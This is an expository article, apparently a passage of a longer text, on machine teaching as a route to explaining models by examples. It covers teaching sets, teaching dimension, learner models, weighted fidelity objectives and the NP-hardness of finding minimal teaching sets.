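# Finding the smallest set of examples that explains a model: the optimisation problem and the ways of searching for its solution

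## How can a few examples explain a model?

Explanation by examples is a method in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to help people better understand how AI systems behave. A person looks at a few inputs and a trained model's outputs for them, and infers a rule about the model. The method doesn't rely on showing the person a formula or a diagram of the model's internals. This makes it a candidate for explaining deep neural networks and other black-box systems, whose internal workings mean little to most readers even when they can be inspected.

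Choosing the examples is difficult because a model may accept millions of different inputs, a person will look at perhaps ten, and most sets of ten fit many rules. *Machine teaching* is the mathematical study of this choice. Given a rule and a learner, the problem is to find the smallest set of examples, or the easiest set to read, that leads the learner to the rule.

### From the rule back to the data

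A machine learner starts with data and looks for a rule that fits. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes teaching as the inverse problem, in which the teacher already has the rule and looks for data from which the learner will recover it. Formal models of learning usually assume that correctly labelled examples arrive at random, but in teaching, according to *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024), the teacher carefully chooses the whole collection.

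Examples can teach a rule that the teacher knows but cannot pass on directly. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She cannot put the boundaries between these kinds into a student's head, so she picks out rock samples to show. A program that explains a model is in a similar position. It can run the model on any input, so it has complete access to the model's behaviour, but it has no short statement of that behaviour for a person to read.

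When the rule is a trained model, the label in each example is whatever the model outputs, right or wrong. If a rock classifier labels granite as sedimentary, the example pairs granite with "sedimentary", because the person is learning to predict the classifier's output. Correcting the label would give them a false account of the model.

### Definitions

The *target model* f is the trained model, or the part of its behaviour that needs explaining. An *example* is an input x together with the output f(x). A *hypothesis* is a rule that the learner could come to believe, and the *hypothesis class* H is the set of all such rules. A hypothesis is *consistent* with a set of examples if it gives the stated output for each one.

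The *learner model* L is the assumed procedure by which the learner turns examples into a hypothesis, and L(S) is the hypothesis it infers from a set S. The oldest and most basic learner model is elimination, in which the learner rules out every hypothesis inconsistent with S and believes one of the rest. Other learner models add a preference for simplicity, so the learner picks the simplest remaining hypothesis. In both cases the learner has to check hypotheses against examples, and the theory has mostly assumed that it does so without error. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) drops that assumption because both people and large language models make mistakes. For example, if the target is "numbers that end in 7" and the teacher shows 27 with the label yes, a learner who mistakes 27 for a prime will still think the rule might be "primes".

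For the eliminating learner, a *teaching set* for f is a set S of examples such that f is the only hypothesis in H consistent with all of S. The *teaching dimension* of f is the number of examples in its smallest teaching set. For a whole class it is the largest such number,

$$TD(H) = \max_{h \in H} \ \min_{S \in T(h)} |S|,$$

where T(h) is the collection of all teaching sets for h. So the class is as hard to teach as its hardest member.

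The formula comes from *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992), which also requires a teaching set to work for every learner that stays consistent with the examples. This prevents the teacher and learner from cheating by agreeing beforehand on a code in which a certain input stands for the rule, whatever the input's label. One example could then teach any rule, but a person who did not know the code would learn nothing from it.

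### Ten integers

Suppose the inputs are the integers from 1 to 10, and the target model outputs "yes" for 6 and above and "no" for anything lower. The learner considers only threshold rules of the form "yes for t and above", where t is an integer from 1 (always yes) to 11 (never yes). There are eleven such hypotheses, and the target is t = 6.

The example (5, no) eliminates every threshold from 1 to 5, since each of those rules gives yes for 5. The example (6, yes) eliminates every threshold from 7 to 11. Only t = 6 is left, so the two examples form a teaching set. A single example is not enough, because even the best one leaves six possible rules.

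| Examples shown | Thresholds still possible | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 to 11 | 11 |
| (6, yes) | 1 to 6 | 6 |
| (5, no) | 6 to 11 | 6 |
| (3, no), (8, yes) | 4 to 8 | 5 |
| (2, no), (3, no), (8, yes), (9, yes) | 4 to 8 | 5 |
| (5, no), (6, yes) | 6 | 1 |

If the examples are drawn at random instead, the learner cannot be certain of the target until it has seen both 5 and 6, because the rule with threshold 5 differs from the target only on the integer 5, and the rule with threshold 7 differs only on the integer 6. Two integers drawn at random have a 1 in 45 chance of being that pair. If the learner keeps drawing without repeats, it needs a little over seven of the ten integers on average. A learner that chooses its own questions never needs more than four, because it can halve the remaining range each time.

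The gap widens with the number of inputs. Zhu and colleagues work through the continuous version, in which the learner must locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A learner given random examples needs on the order of 1,000, a learner that asks questions needs about 10, and a teacher needs 2, placed no more than 0.001 apart on either side of the threshold. If the tolerance shrinks, the first two numbers grow, but the teacher still needs only 2.

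Two examples can be enough because the learner has already ruled out everything except thresholds, so the examples only have to identify which threshold it is. Zhu and colleagues compare the teaching set to a coded message and the learner to the decoder, and the message can be short when the decoder supplies most of the information. Ferri and colleagues observed the same effect in a richer setting, where the hypotheses were programs in P3, a small language that can express any computation. The sets of examples that identified a program were usually smaller than the program itself.

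A teaching set is therefore relative to a hypothesis class. If the learner also considers intervals, such as "yes from 6 to 8", the same two examples fit five rules, and the teacher needs to add (10, yes). If the learner considers every possible assignment of yes and no to the ten integers, the teacher needs all ten examples.

The number of hypotheses matters less than one might expect. Goldman and Kearns describe a class that, on ten integers, also has eleven members: the rule "always yes", and ten rules that each give no for exactly one integer. To teach "always yes", the teacher must show all ten integers, because each example rules out only one possible exception. Without that rule, the teaching dimension drops from ten to one, because showing the exception is enough to identify any of the remaining rules. A person who suspects that a model may have one hidden exception anywhere faces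 the same problem as the learner of "always yes", and no short list of examples can rule that exception out.

Every rule in that class already agrees with "always yes" on at least nine of the ten integers, so ten examples are needed almost entirely because the learner must end up with exactly the target. People who want to understand a model can often accept a small share of wrong predictions, and a neural network will rarely match exactly any rule that a person would think of. The goal of explanation is therefore usually close agreement, which has to be weighed against the number and difficulty of the examples.

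### Where teaching sets come from

Three groups in computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time learning requires, arrived at the idea independently around 1990. In the report *Teachability in Computational Learning*, Shinohara and Miyano (1990) called a set of examples that singles out the target a "key"; the journal version followed in 1991. In *On Exact Specification by Examples*, Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues (1992) wrote of examples that "specify" a function, and of the function's "specification number". Goldman and Kearns, whose journal article appeared in 1995, introduced the term "teaching dimension". Some later papers call such a set of examples a "witness set".

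Early results show that how much a teacher helps depends on the standard of success. Shinohara and Miyano constructed a class much like the one with single exceptions and proved that a learner can learn it from a moderate number of random examples, while no moderate number of chosen examples teaches it. This is possible because the learner with random examples only has to be approximately right with high probability, whereas the teacher has to bring every consistent learner to the exact target. Anthony and colleagues found that linearly separable Boolean functions are better behaved, since each has exactly one smallest specifying set. These functions add up weighted yes/no inputs and compare the sum with a threshold.

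None of this work was meant to explain anything to a person. The hypothesis classes were mathematical, and the learner could be any procedure consistent with the examples. The University of Bergen's *Machine Teaching for Explainable AI*, a joint project with the Valencian Research Institute for AI and two Norwegian energy companies, Equinor and Eviny, is one of the later efforts that changed both. Its learner is the human user, and its target is a black-box model or part of one. The project's publications, listed on the university's *Papers* page, begin in 2018 with theory about infinite hypothesis classes. By 2024 they include a study of whether inspecting a time-series classifier benefits its end-users.

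The project description hosted by the Research Council of Norway argues for explaining models with examples on the grounds that every machine learning model is built from data, so data are the natural common language between the model and its user. That seems right for pictures of letters, which a person can take in at a glance. It is less obvious for a customer record with two hundred columns, which a model can process easily but a person can hardly read. The project therefore emphasises *simple* examples, since even a small set doesn't help a user who can't read the examples in it.

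A second line of work, Bayesian teaching, assumes that the learner, after seeing the examples, assigns a probability to each possible account of the model. The teacher favours examples that raise the probability of the right one. *I-CEE* (2023), a method for explaining image classifiers, also treats the explaining program as a teacher and the user as a student, and fits a separate learner model to each user's expertise. Like the Bergen project, these approaches state their assumptions about the learner. According to *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), every XAI method has such assumptions, whether or not its designers write them down. Stated assumptions may still be wrong, since someone who teaches a human generally has no idea which hypotheses the human is considering, as Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues point out in *Teaching a black-box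 learner*.

### Typical cases and lists of features

Many explanations by example show a typical yes and a typical no. For the ten integers these might be 8 and 3, each in the middle of its group. They give a fair picture of the two groups but leave five thresholds possible. The teaching set consists of the least typical members, 5 and 6, because these are where the competing rules disagree. Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), who studied how people teach machines, also observe that a good teacher of a threshold immediately picks the two examples closest to the true boundary. Teachers of people use a related device called the near miss, a case that just fails to qualify. Schmid (2024) traces its use in work on explanation back to Patrick Winston's research of 1970.

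Teaching sets do not always lie at the boundary. If we replace the eliminating learner with one that gives each integer the label of the nearest example it has seen, the typical cases, (3, no) and (8, yes), form a teaching set. This learner labels 5 as no, because 5 is closer to 3, and 6 as yes, because 6 is closer to 8, and it gets all ten integers right. Whether a set of examples teaches depends on what the learner does with it, and selecting examples only because they are typical does not take this into account.

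Feature attribution, the other familiar kind of explanation, takes one input and weights each of its features by its importance to the model's output. *Streamlining models with explanations in the learning loop* notes that people usually keep this information manageable by looking at the few heaviest features and assuming that the model decided essentially on those, which may not match what the model did. Attribution is also limited when the weights are correct. The ten integers have a single feature, their size, which would receive all the weight for every input, and the reader would still not know where the model's answer changes from no to yes.

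Still, knowing which features matter can help a learner a great deal, because it shrinks the hypothesis class. Suppose a model has ten yes/no features and the learner considers every possible rule about them. A teaching set must then contain all 1,024 possible inputs. If the learner already knows that the output depends only on two particular features, four examples are enough, one for each combination of their values. The two kinds of explanation can therefore work together, with the list of features narrowing down the rules and the examples identifying the right one among those that remain.

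## What exactly is being minimised?

The two examples that teach the threshold rule on ten integers are easy to find by eye, but to find such sets for other models, a program needs the problem written as a formula. That formula uses the operator *argmin*. For a function g, min g is the lowest value that g reaches, and argmin g is the input at which g reaches it. If the bus takes 30 minutes, the train 20 and the car 25, the min is 20 minutes and the argmin is the train. The teaching dimension of a hypothesis is a min, the smallest number of examples that teach it, but an explanation needs the argmin, which is the set of examples itself.

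A natural first attempt is to look for the smallest set of examples consistent with the model:

$$\operatorname{argmin}_{S}\ \delta(S) \quad \text{subject to } f \text{ being consistent with } S.$$

This formula has a useless solution, the empty set. The empty set contains no example that could conflict with the model, and it takes no effort to read. Forbidding it doesn't fix the formula, because any single example would then be enough. The model labelled the examples, so every set is consistent with it and the consistency condition excludes nothing.

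The missing condition concerns the learner. The strict form of the problem is

$$S^* \in \operatorname{argmin}_{S}\ \delta(S) \quad \text{subject to } L(S) = f,$$

where S ranges over sets of examples labelled by the target model. In words: among all the sets that lead the learner to f, choose one with the lowest complexity. For the eliminating learner, with δ as the number of examples, the solution is a smallest teaching set. The empty set can still win, but only if the learner would assume f without seeing anything, and then there is nothing to explain.

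The condition L(S) = f has to mean that the learner's rule gives the same outputs as f, however the learner words it. Someone who concludes "B and A" has understood a model that computes "A and B". Ferri and colleagues show that if the teacher insists on one of two equivalent formulas and the learner prefers the other, the teacher will look for an example that separates them and never find one. In a rich language, both sides may be unaware that the formulas are equivalent, since no program can decide this in every case.

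### How many examples teach "A and B"?

Suppose each input consists of two bits, A and B, which could record whether the letters A and B appear in an image. The four possible inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with A first. A rule assigns yes or no to each input, so there are sixteen possible rules. The target model outputs yes only for 11, so it computes "A and B".

An eliminating learner that starts with all sixteen rules needs examples of all four inputs, because each example halves the number of rules left, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1.

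If the learner prefers simpler rules, it tries them in the order False (always no), True (always yes), A, B, not-A, not-B, "A and B", then the other nine, and picks the first one that fits the examples. The teacher then only has to rule out the six rules ahead of the target, "A and B".

- False differs from the target only on 11, so the set must contain (11, yes). That example also rules out not-A and not-B.
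- A differs from the target only on 10, so the set must contain (10, no).
- B differs from the target only on 01, so the set must contain (01, no).
- True gives yes for everything, so either of the two "no" examples rules it out.

These three examples are therefore enough, and no other set of three works. The rule "A equals B" also fits them, and only the input 00 would distinguish it from the target, but the learner reaches the target first and stops there. Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2018), in *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes*, call this kind of preference a learning bias. The learner uses it to choose between rules, and the teacher uses it to decide which examples it can leave out.

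Learners can also weigh probabilities. Simon and Telle (2023), in *MAP- and MLE-Based Teaching*, which appeared in a journal in 2024, define a learner with two ingredients. A *prior* P(h) is the probability it gives to each hypothesis h before seeing any examples. A *likelihood* P(S|h) is the probability that it would be shown the set S if h were true, and this is zero whenever h is inconsistent with S. The MAP-learner (for "maximum a posteriori") returns the hypothesis with the largest product

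$$P(h) \cdot P(S \mid h).$$

If two hypotheses tie for the largest product of prior and likelihood, the learner returns a question mark, so the teacher must choose examples that give the target a larger product than every other hypothesis. The MLE-learner (maximum likelihood estimation) is the special case in which all priors are equal, so only the likelihood matters.

The two earlier learners are special cases too. Suppose the learner assumes that someone picked the inputs uniformly at random and then looked up their labels. Every consistent rule then gives S the same likelihood. A MAP-learner whose priors decrease from one rule to the next returns the consistent rule with the highest prior, as the learner with a simplicity preference does. An MLE-learner can't choose between the consistent rules until only one is left, so it behaves like the eliminating learner.

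Something new happens when the likelihoods differ. One of Simon and Telle's settings has only positive examples, meaning inputs for which the rule says yes. Suppose the learner expects a random draw from those inputs, and the teacher shows 11. Under "A and B" this was the only input that could have come up, so its likelihood is 1. Under A it is 1/2, because 10 was just as likely, and under True it is 1/4. An MLE-learner concludes "A and B" from this one example. (False has no positive examples, so it drops out of the class.)

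A preference for simple rules works against this. Suppose the rules are ordered True, A, B, not-A, not-B, "A and B" and so on, and each has half the prior of the one before it. After the learner sees 11 once, True and A tie, so it returns a question mark. The teacher has to show 11 five times before the lack of any other input outweighs the low prior of "A and B".

So the smallest collection for the same target on four inputs can be four examples, three, one, or one example shown five times, depending only on the learner. The repeats count as evidence because this last learner assumes that the same input can come up more than once. Simon and Telle compare learners that do and don't allow repeats, and that do and don't take order into account. If repeats are allowed, order doesn't affect how many examples the teacher needs. Apart from that, no assumption always lets the teacher use the fewest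 examples.

They also ask how few examples would be enough if the teacher could choose the learner's priors and likelihoods. With the best choice for each type of learner, an MLE-learner needs either the same number as a MAP-learner or one more. The MLE-learner cannot learn anything from the empty set, since with equal priors and no evidence every hypothesis ties. These numbers are lower bounds, and a person, who has their own priors, will usually need more examples than a learner whose priors and likelihoods were chosen by the teacher.

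Once a learner with a fixed order of preference has chosen the right rule, it keeps that rule when given more correct examples, because the rule stays first among those that fit. Simon and Telle point out that a MAP-learner, which is probabilistic, can switch to another hypothesis after new examples that support its current one. Adding examples to an explanation may therefore teach something false, as well as making it longer to read.

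### Accepting some disagreement

The strict form has no solution if the learner could never come to believe f, as is usual when a person is learning about a neural network. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, suggests replacing such a target with the closest member of the hypothesis class. The alternative is to keep f as the standard and charge for disagreement. This gives the softened form,

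$$S^* \in \operatorname{argmin}_{S}\ \big[\,\delta(S) + w \cdot \text{loss}(L(S), f)\,\big],$$

where the fidelity loss is the share of inputs on which the learner's rule and the model differ, and w is a positive weight. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) applies the same idea to people: fidelity there is the agreement between what a person predicts an AI will answer and what it does answer.

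The table shows how the softened form behaves in the two-bit case, using the learner with the simplicity preference and with δ set to the number of examples.

| Examples shown | Learner infers | Loss | Total for w = 8 | Total for w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | False | 1/4 | 2 | 5 |
| (11, yes) | True | 3/4 | 7 | 16 |
| (11, yes), (10, no) | B | 1/4 | 4 | 7 |
| (11, yes), (01, no) | A | 1/4 | 4 | 7 |
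| (11, yes), (10, no), (01, no) | "A and B" | 0 | 3 | 3 |

With no examples, the learner defaults to False, which is wrong on one input in four. The empty set therefore has an objective value of w/4, while the teaching set has a value of 3, so the empty set is the minimiser until w exceeds 12. No other set is best at any weight, because every set that fails to teach the target leaves a loss of at least 1/4, which the empty set achieves without using any examples. The single example (11, yes) increases the loss, because it makes the learner switch from False to True.

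Zhu's 2013 paper contains a similar case. The learner has to decide which of two overlapping bell curves produced the data. The teacher may only show values within a distance d of zero, and each value shown adds c to the total being minimised. If c is at least as large as d, the teacher does best by showing nothing and leaving the learner with its prior.

### Choosing the weight

The weight w sets how much an example must improve fidelity to justify the effort of reading it. At w = 10, an example must raise fidelity by at least ten percentage points, and at w = 20 five points are enough. The teaching set for "A and B" gains 25 points with three examples, an average of about eight points each. The best choice is therefore to show no examples at w = 10 and all three, which give a complete explanation, at w = 20. Choosing the weight arbitrarily can leave the reader with no explanation at all.

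It gets worse as the behaviour that needs explaining gets rarer. Take a model with n bits that outputs yes only when all of them are 1, and a learner that tries False, True and then combinations of bits joined by "and", shortest first. By the argument used for two bits, the teacher needs n + 1 examples: the input with every bit on, and one input for each bit with only that bit off. The default answer False is wrong on one input in 2ⁿ. The empty set then wins until w exceeds

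$$(n+1) \cdot 2^n,$$

which is 12 for two bits and 11,264 for ten. A fraud detector that flags one payment in a thousand has the same structure. Someone who thinks it never flags anything already predicts it with 99.9% fidelity, and the flagged payments are probably the reason they wanted an explanation.

People usually start with a more informed default than "always no". Without explanations, the participants in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* predicted an image classifier's correct answers better than its mistakes. A person who expects the model to be right will have high fidelity to any accurate model before seeing any examples. The examples could then improve that person's predictions only on the model's mistakes, which are a small share of the inputs.

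One response is to set w so high that the softened form gives the same answer as the strict one. If there are N inputs, any rule other than f is wrong on at least one and so incurs a penalty of at least w/N. A weight above N times δ(S\*), where S\* is the best strict solution, therefore guarantees an exact match. For two bits this bound is 4 × 3 = 12, the threshold found above. For images, N is astronomical, and a weight that large would justify adding any number of examples to remove one wrong prediction.

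It seems better to change how the loss counts errors. Instead of the error rate over all inputs, the loss could be the average of two error rates, one for inputs where the model outputs yes and one for inputs where it outputs no. False then has a loss of 1/2, because it gets every "yes" input wrong and every "no" input right, and the threshold for "A and B" falls from 12 to 6. In the ten-bit version, the empty set stops winning at a weight of about 8 instead of 11,264. The full set of eleven examples wins only above 2,046. At weights in between, shorter sets win, and these teach rules that require only some of the bits. The designer still has to decide which errors matter, but that depends on how the model will be used, so it is easier to decide than an abstract weight.

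The weight can also go altogether. Zhu and colleagues give two alternatives. One fixes a tolerance ε and minimises effort:

$$\min_S\ \delta(S) \quad \text{subject to } \text{loss}(L(S), f) \le \varepsilon.$$

The other fixes a budget b for the effort and minimises the loss:

$$\min_S\ \text{loss}(L(S), f) \quad \text{subject to } \delta(S) \le b.$$

*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) uses the budget form for a problem in which people teach robots by demonstration. For explanations, the budget is easier to choose than w, because a designer may well know how many examples a user will look at, while w has no natural value.

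The budget form can also find sets that the weighted form misses. With two bits and the averaged loss, the pair (11, yes), (01, no) teaches the rule A, which has a loss of only 1/6. A budget of two examples selects this pair or its mirror image, which teaches B. The weighted form selects the empty set when w is below 6 and the full teaching set when w is above 6. At exactly 6, those two sets and both pairs tie, so the weighted form never selects either pair outright. A designer who varied only w could easily conclude that there was no useful compromise.

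A different kind of loss looks at what the learner believes instead of what it predicts. For a learner that assigns probabilities to hypotheses, Zhu's 2013 paper minimises

$$-\log P(f \mid S) + \gamma\,|S|,$$

where P(f|S) is the probability that the learner gives to the target after seeing S, and γ is the cost per example. With logarithms to base 2, a learner that starts with sixteen equally probable rules has a loss of 4. Each of the four examples in the two-bit case reduces it by 1, so there is no sudden jump at the end and any γ below 1 gives the full teaching set.

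Any set that leaves the learner with at least one equally probable rival has a loss of 1 or more. If γ is smaller than 1 divided by the teaching dimension, using fewer examples never makes up for leaving a rival in place, so the formula returns a smallest teaching set. The teacher doesn't know the teaching dimension in advance, but it is always below the number of hypotheses, so Zhu uses 1 divided by that number as a safe value. The drawback of this loss for explanation is that a learner who cannot decide between the target and a rule that differs from it on one input in a million has a loss of 1, even though either belief would let them predict the model almost perfectly.

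### A search with a learner inside it

All these formulas contain L(S), and this is what makes them unusual as optimisation problems. To find L(S) one has to run a learner, and many learners solve an optimisation problem of their own. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, writes the two problems together. In the notation used here, the teacher's problem is

$$\min_{S,\,h}\ \delta(S) + w \cdot \text{loss}(h, f)$$

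subject to the learner's problem,

$$h = \operatorname{argmin}_{h' \in H}\ \Big[\sum_{(x,y) \in S} \text{error}(h'(x), y) + \text{penalty}(h')\Big].$$

Mathematicians call this a two-level or bilevel problem. The outer search is over data and the inner one is over hypotheses. To evaluate one candidate set, a program does the following:

1. It takes a set S and asks the target model for the labels.
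2. It runs the learner on S and obtains a hypothesis h.
3. It compares h with f to get the loss, and adds the complexity of S.
4. It keeps S if the total is lower than the best so far, and moves on to another set.

Zhu weights the effort instead of the loss. His weight is 1/w, so the threshold of 12 in the two-bit case would become 1/12.

The inner and outer problems both minimise an error plus a penalty, but the learner's penalty is for complicated hypotheses and the teacher's is for complicated data. A simplicity preference fits this scheme if the penalty is the rule's position in the order and any error on S outweighs every possible penalty. The eliminating learner can end up with several rules, so Zhu and colleagues let h be the whole set of surviving rules, with a loss of zero if f is the only survivor and infinity otherwise. The teaching dimension is then a special case.

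They also allow the loss to be an error rate on test inputs, so the formula needs no target parameters. Explanation depends on this, because there is no sensible distance between a neural network's weights and a rule in someone's head, but we can always compare the network's answers with the person's.

A small example from regression shows why the teacher has to solve the inner problem instead of guessing at it. The target is the line y = θ\*x, and the learner has to find the slope. If it uses ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest squared error, one point on the line is enough. If it uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared slope, the same point fails because the penalty pulls the estimate towards zero. With one example (x, y) the ridge learner arrives at

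$$\hat\theta = \frac{xy}{x^2 + \lambda}.$$

When θ\* = 1 and λ = 1, the correctly labelled example (1, 1) teaches a slope of 1/2. Zhu and colleagues have the teacher raise the label to offset the pull towards zero, and the example (1, 2) teaches a slope of exactly 1.

A teacher who is explaining a model can't do this, because the label has to be the model's actual output. Zhu and colleagues call a teacher under this restriction "honest", and one that may pair any label with any input "lying". The honest teacher can still choose x. The example (3, 3) teaches a slope of 0.9, and (10, 10) teaches about 0.99, but no finite set of honest examples teaches exactly 1, so the strict form has no solution here even though the target is in the learner's hypothesis class. The softened form has a solution if the size of x is limited.

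In this example the teacher never had to run the learner, because the formula for the estimate replaced the inner argmin. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, describes a general version of this shortcut for certain learners whose problem is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no false minimum). Equations called the KKT conditions identify the learner's solution, and the teacher can add them to its own problem and solve a single-level problem. This shortcut isn't available when the learner is a person, so a program has to simulate the person with a learner model, and the result is optimal only for that model.

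### What counts as complexity

The measure δ represents the effort of using the examples. The simplest choice is to count them, but Zhu and colleagues note that some items may be more mentally demanding for a student than others, and their formula allows a different effort value for each item.

*The Teaching Size* (Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2019) measures a teaching set by the total length of its examples instead of their number. The difference matters when inputs vary in length, as strings and programs do, because several short examples may be easier to take in than a single very long one. In the two-bit case, every example takes three bits, two for the input and one for the label, so the teaching set's size is 9 instead of 3, and it is still the smallest. But the threshold for w rises from 12 to 36, so a weight that worked for one measure can't be reused for another.

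Effort can also depend on how the examples relate to each other, for instance on the gap between the two that teach a threshold. Zhu's 2013 paper considers a learner who has trouble telling similar items apart, and sets the effort to c divided by the smallest gap between two examples. A narrower gap improves precision but increases effort. The best trade-off for this learner is a gap of exactly c, which is a bit wider than the gap that would locate the threshold most precisely.

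The University of Bergen's project built its 2023 framework around measures of this kind. The target model is a neural network that looks at images of letters, which may be rotated or resized, and computes a yes/no rule about which letters are present. The complexity of an example is the number of letters in the image. The learner model is a person who strongly prefers some of these rules to others, with the preference based on Karnaugh maps, a grid method engineers use to simplify logical formulas. The framework trades the complexity of the examples against the fidelity the person reaches. The project also tested the resulting examples on people.

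This is the softened form with a specific learner and a specific δ, but unlike most work on explanation, it doesn't penalise a rule's complexity directly. A method that writes out a rule for the user usually balances the rule's fidelity against its complexity. In the Bergen framework, the user forms the rule in their own terms, so there is no written rule to penalise. Complicated rules are still penalised indirectly, because a learner who prefers simple rules needs more examples before accepting a complicated one.

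If the total for a set is the number of letters in all its images, a blank image adds nothing to it. In the two-bit case, the images for 11, 10 and 01 contain four letters between them and the image for 00 is blank, so the sets with three and four examples tie. This may be harmless, but a model with many irrelevant backgrounds would have many examples that add nothing to the total, and a user still has to look at each one. Adding a small constant for each image would fix this. A 2022 master's thesis at the University of Bergen began to examine how well such counts match the effort people experience with the letter images.

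### When several sets tie

Ties can occur under any measure. For example, with the same two bits and the learner that prefers simpler rules, the target could be the rule A. Only False and True come before A, so the teacher needs one "yes" example to rule out False and one "no" example to rule out True. The teacher can use 10 or 11 for the "yes" and 00 or 01 for the "no", which gives four smallest teaching sets.

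| Teaching set for A | Letters in the images | Single-bit rules that fit |
|---|---|---|
| (10, yes), (00, no) | 1 | A |
| (11, yes), (01, no) | 3 | A |
| (11, yes), (00, no) | 2 | A, B |
| (10, yes), (01, no) | 2 | A, not-B |

For the assumed learner, all four sets are equally good, so the argmin contains all of them. Ferri and colleagues avoid ties by fixing a complete order on the sets in advance, from shortest to longest and alphabetically among those of equal length. They then choose the first set that works. This makes the result reproducible, but alphabetical order is unrelated to how well a set explains the model.

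A second measure of complexity is a better tie-breaker. Here, counting letters selects (10, yes), (00, no), and the last column gives another reason to choose that pair. Someone who preferred B to A would draw the wrong conclusion from (11, yes), (00, no), because both letters disappear at once and either could explain the change. In (10, yes), (00, no), only A changes, so neither B nor not-B fits. The pair (11, yes), (01, no) has the same advantage but more letters to read. The designer can rarely be sure of a person's order of preference, so among sets of equal size it makes sense to choose one that would still work if the order were slightly different.

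## How large is the search space, and when can the true optimum be found?

Searching for the best teaching set only requires choosing inputs, because the target model supplies the labels. Each of the n available inputs is either in the set or out of it, so there are 2ⁿ candidate sets. That is 16 sets for the two-bit rule "A and B", which has four possible inputs, and 1,024 for the ten integers. For a pool of 1,000 inputs, the count has 302 digits.

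Limiting the size of the set helps less than one might hope. The number of ways to choose five examples from 1,000 is

$$\binom{1000}{5} = 8{,}250{,}291{,}250{,}200,$$

or about 8.25 trillion. Each candidate also costs a run of the learner. The table assumes that a run takes one millisecond, which is quick for a learner that needs training.

| Examples in the set | Candidate sets from a pool of 1,000 | Time to try them all |
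|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 166,167,000 | 2 days |
| 4 | 41,417,124,750 | 16 months |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 261 years |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 8 trillion years |

A problem with many candidates can still be easy if it can be solved without checking each one. A pack of cards has far more possible orders than there are sets in this table, yet anyone can sort one because sorting doesn't require trying every order. The difficulty of finding the smallest set of examples depends on whether a similar shortcut exists.

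### Teaching as a covering problem

For a learner that eliminates hypotheses, each example rules out the rivals that disagree with the target on that input, and a teaching set has to rule out every rival. Finding the smallest teaching set is therefore a *set cover* problem, which means choosing as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every element. Here the elements are the rival hypotheses, and each example corresponds to the set of rivals it rules out.

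If the learner prefers simpler rules, only the rivals ranked ahead of the target need covering. For "A and B" there are six:

| Example | Rivals it rules out |
|---|---|
| (00, no) | True, not-A, not-B |
| (01, no) | True, B, not-A |
| (10, no) | True, A, not-B |
| (11, yes) | False, not-A, not-B |

The rivals False, A and B each appear in only one row, so any solution must include the last three examples. These three also cover the other rivals.

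Any set cover problem can also be translated into a problem of finding the smallest teaching set. Suppose a hospital wants the fewest interpreters who together speak ten languages. Each interpreter becomes an input, and each language becomes a rule that gives "yes" for exactly the interpreters who speak it. The target is the rule that gives "no" for everyone. Showing an interpreter with the label "no" rules out the rule for every language that person speaks, so the smallest teaching set for the target is the smallest team that covers all ten languages. A program that could always find smallest teaching sets quickly could therefore solve any set cover problem quickly.

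Goldman and Kearns proved this equivalence, and Shinohara and Miyano had shown in 1990 that finding a smallest teaching set is *NP-hard*. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the instance's size. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, because such an algorithm would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one.

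*On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* (Servedio, 2001) shows that the problem is still NP-hard for intersections of two halfspaces, a much less artificial hypothesis class than the interpreters. A loan model that approves an applicant when two weighted scores both exceed their thresholds is a rule of this type.

Accepting a set that is nearly the smallest makes the search only somewhat easier. *Minimum Consistent Subset in Trees and Interval Graphs* (Banik, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites the known limit: for some constant c, it is NP-hard to approximate set cover within a factor of c · log n. In teaching, n is the number of rivals. A simple greedy method already achieves a logarithmic factor, so there is little room for a fast method with a better guarantee. This factor grows slowly with n, but it can still make an explanation much longer. A rule that requires each of ten features to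 be on, off or either has 59,048 rivals of the same form, and the natural logarithm of 59,048 is about 11. Even a factor of 3 would turn a four-example explanation into one with twelve.

These results concern the worst case, and the problem may be much easier for a particular model. They also assume that someone can list the rival hypotheses. With ten yes/no features and no restriction on the rules, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ hypotheses, too many for a program to write out the covering problem.

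### What a small answer buys

An explanation should contain only a few examples, and searching for a teaching set of fixed size k is tractable in theory. There are at most nᵏ sets to try, which is polynomial in n, so even the 261-year search for five examples counts as tractable. But because k is the exponent, doubling the pool multiplies the work by about 4 for pairs, 32 for sets of five and over 1,000 for sets of ten.

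A better algorithm would keep the exponent of n fixed as k grows. Its running time could still grow very quickly with k, but it could handle larger pools. Problems with such an algorithm are called *fixed-parameter tractable*. Set cover, with solution size as the parameter, is a standard example of a problem that probably isn't (it is W[2]-hard). So with a pool of 1,000, brute force can give exact answers for sets of two or three examples, but sets of five are practical only if something else makes the problem easier.

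Having few rivals makes the optimum much easier to find than having a short answer does. With m rivals, a program can store the smallest set of examples found so far that rules out each of the 2ᵐ combinations of rivals, updating this table as it goes through the pool. For 20 rivals and 1,000 inputs, this takes about a billion simple steps, which a computer can do in seconds, however many examples the answer contains. If a learner's simplicity preference puts the target near the front of the order, the target has few rivals, so it may be possible to find the optimum even though the hypothesis class is enormous.

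### The nearest-neighbour learner

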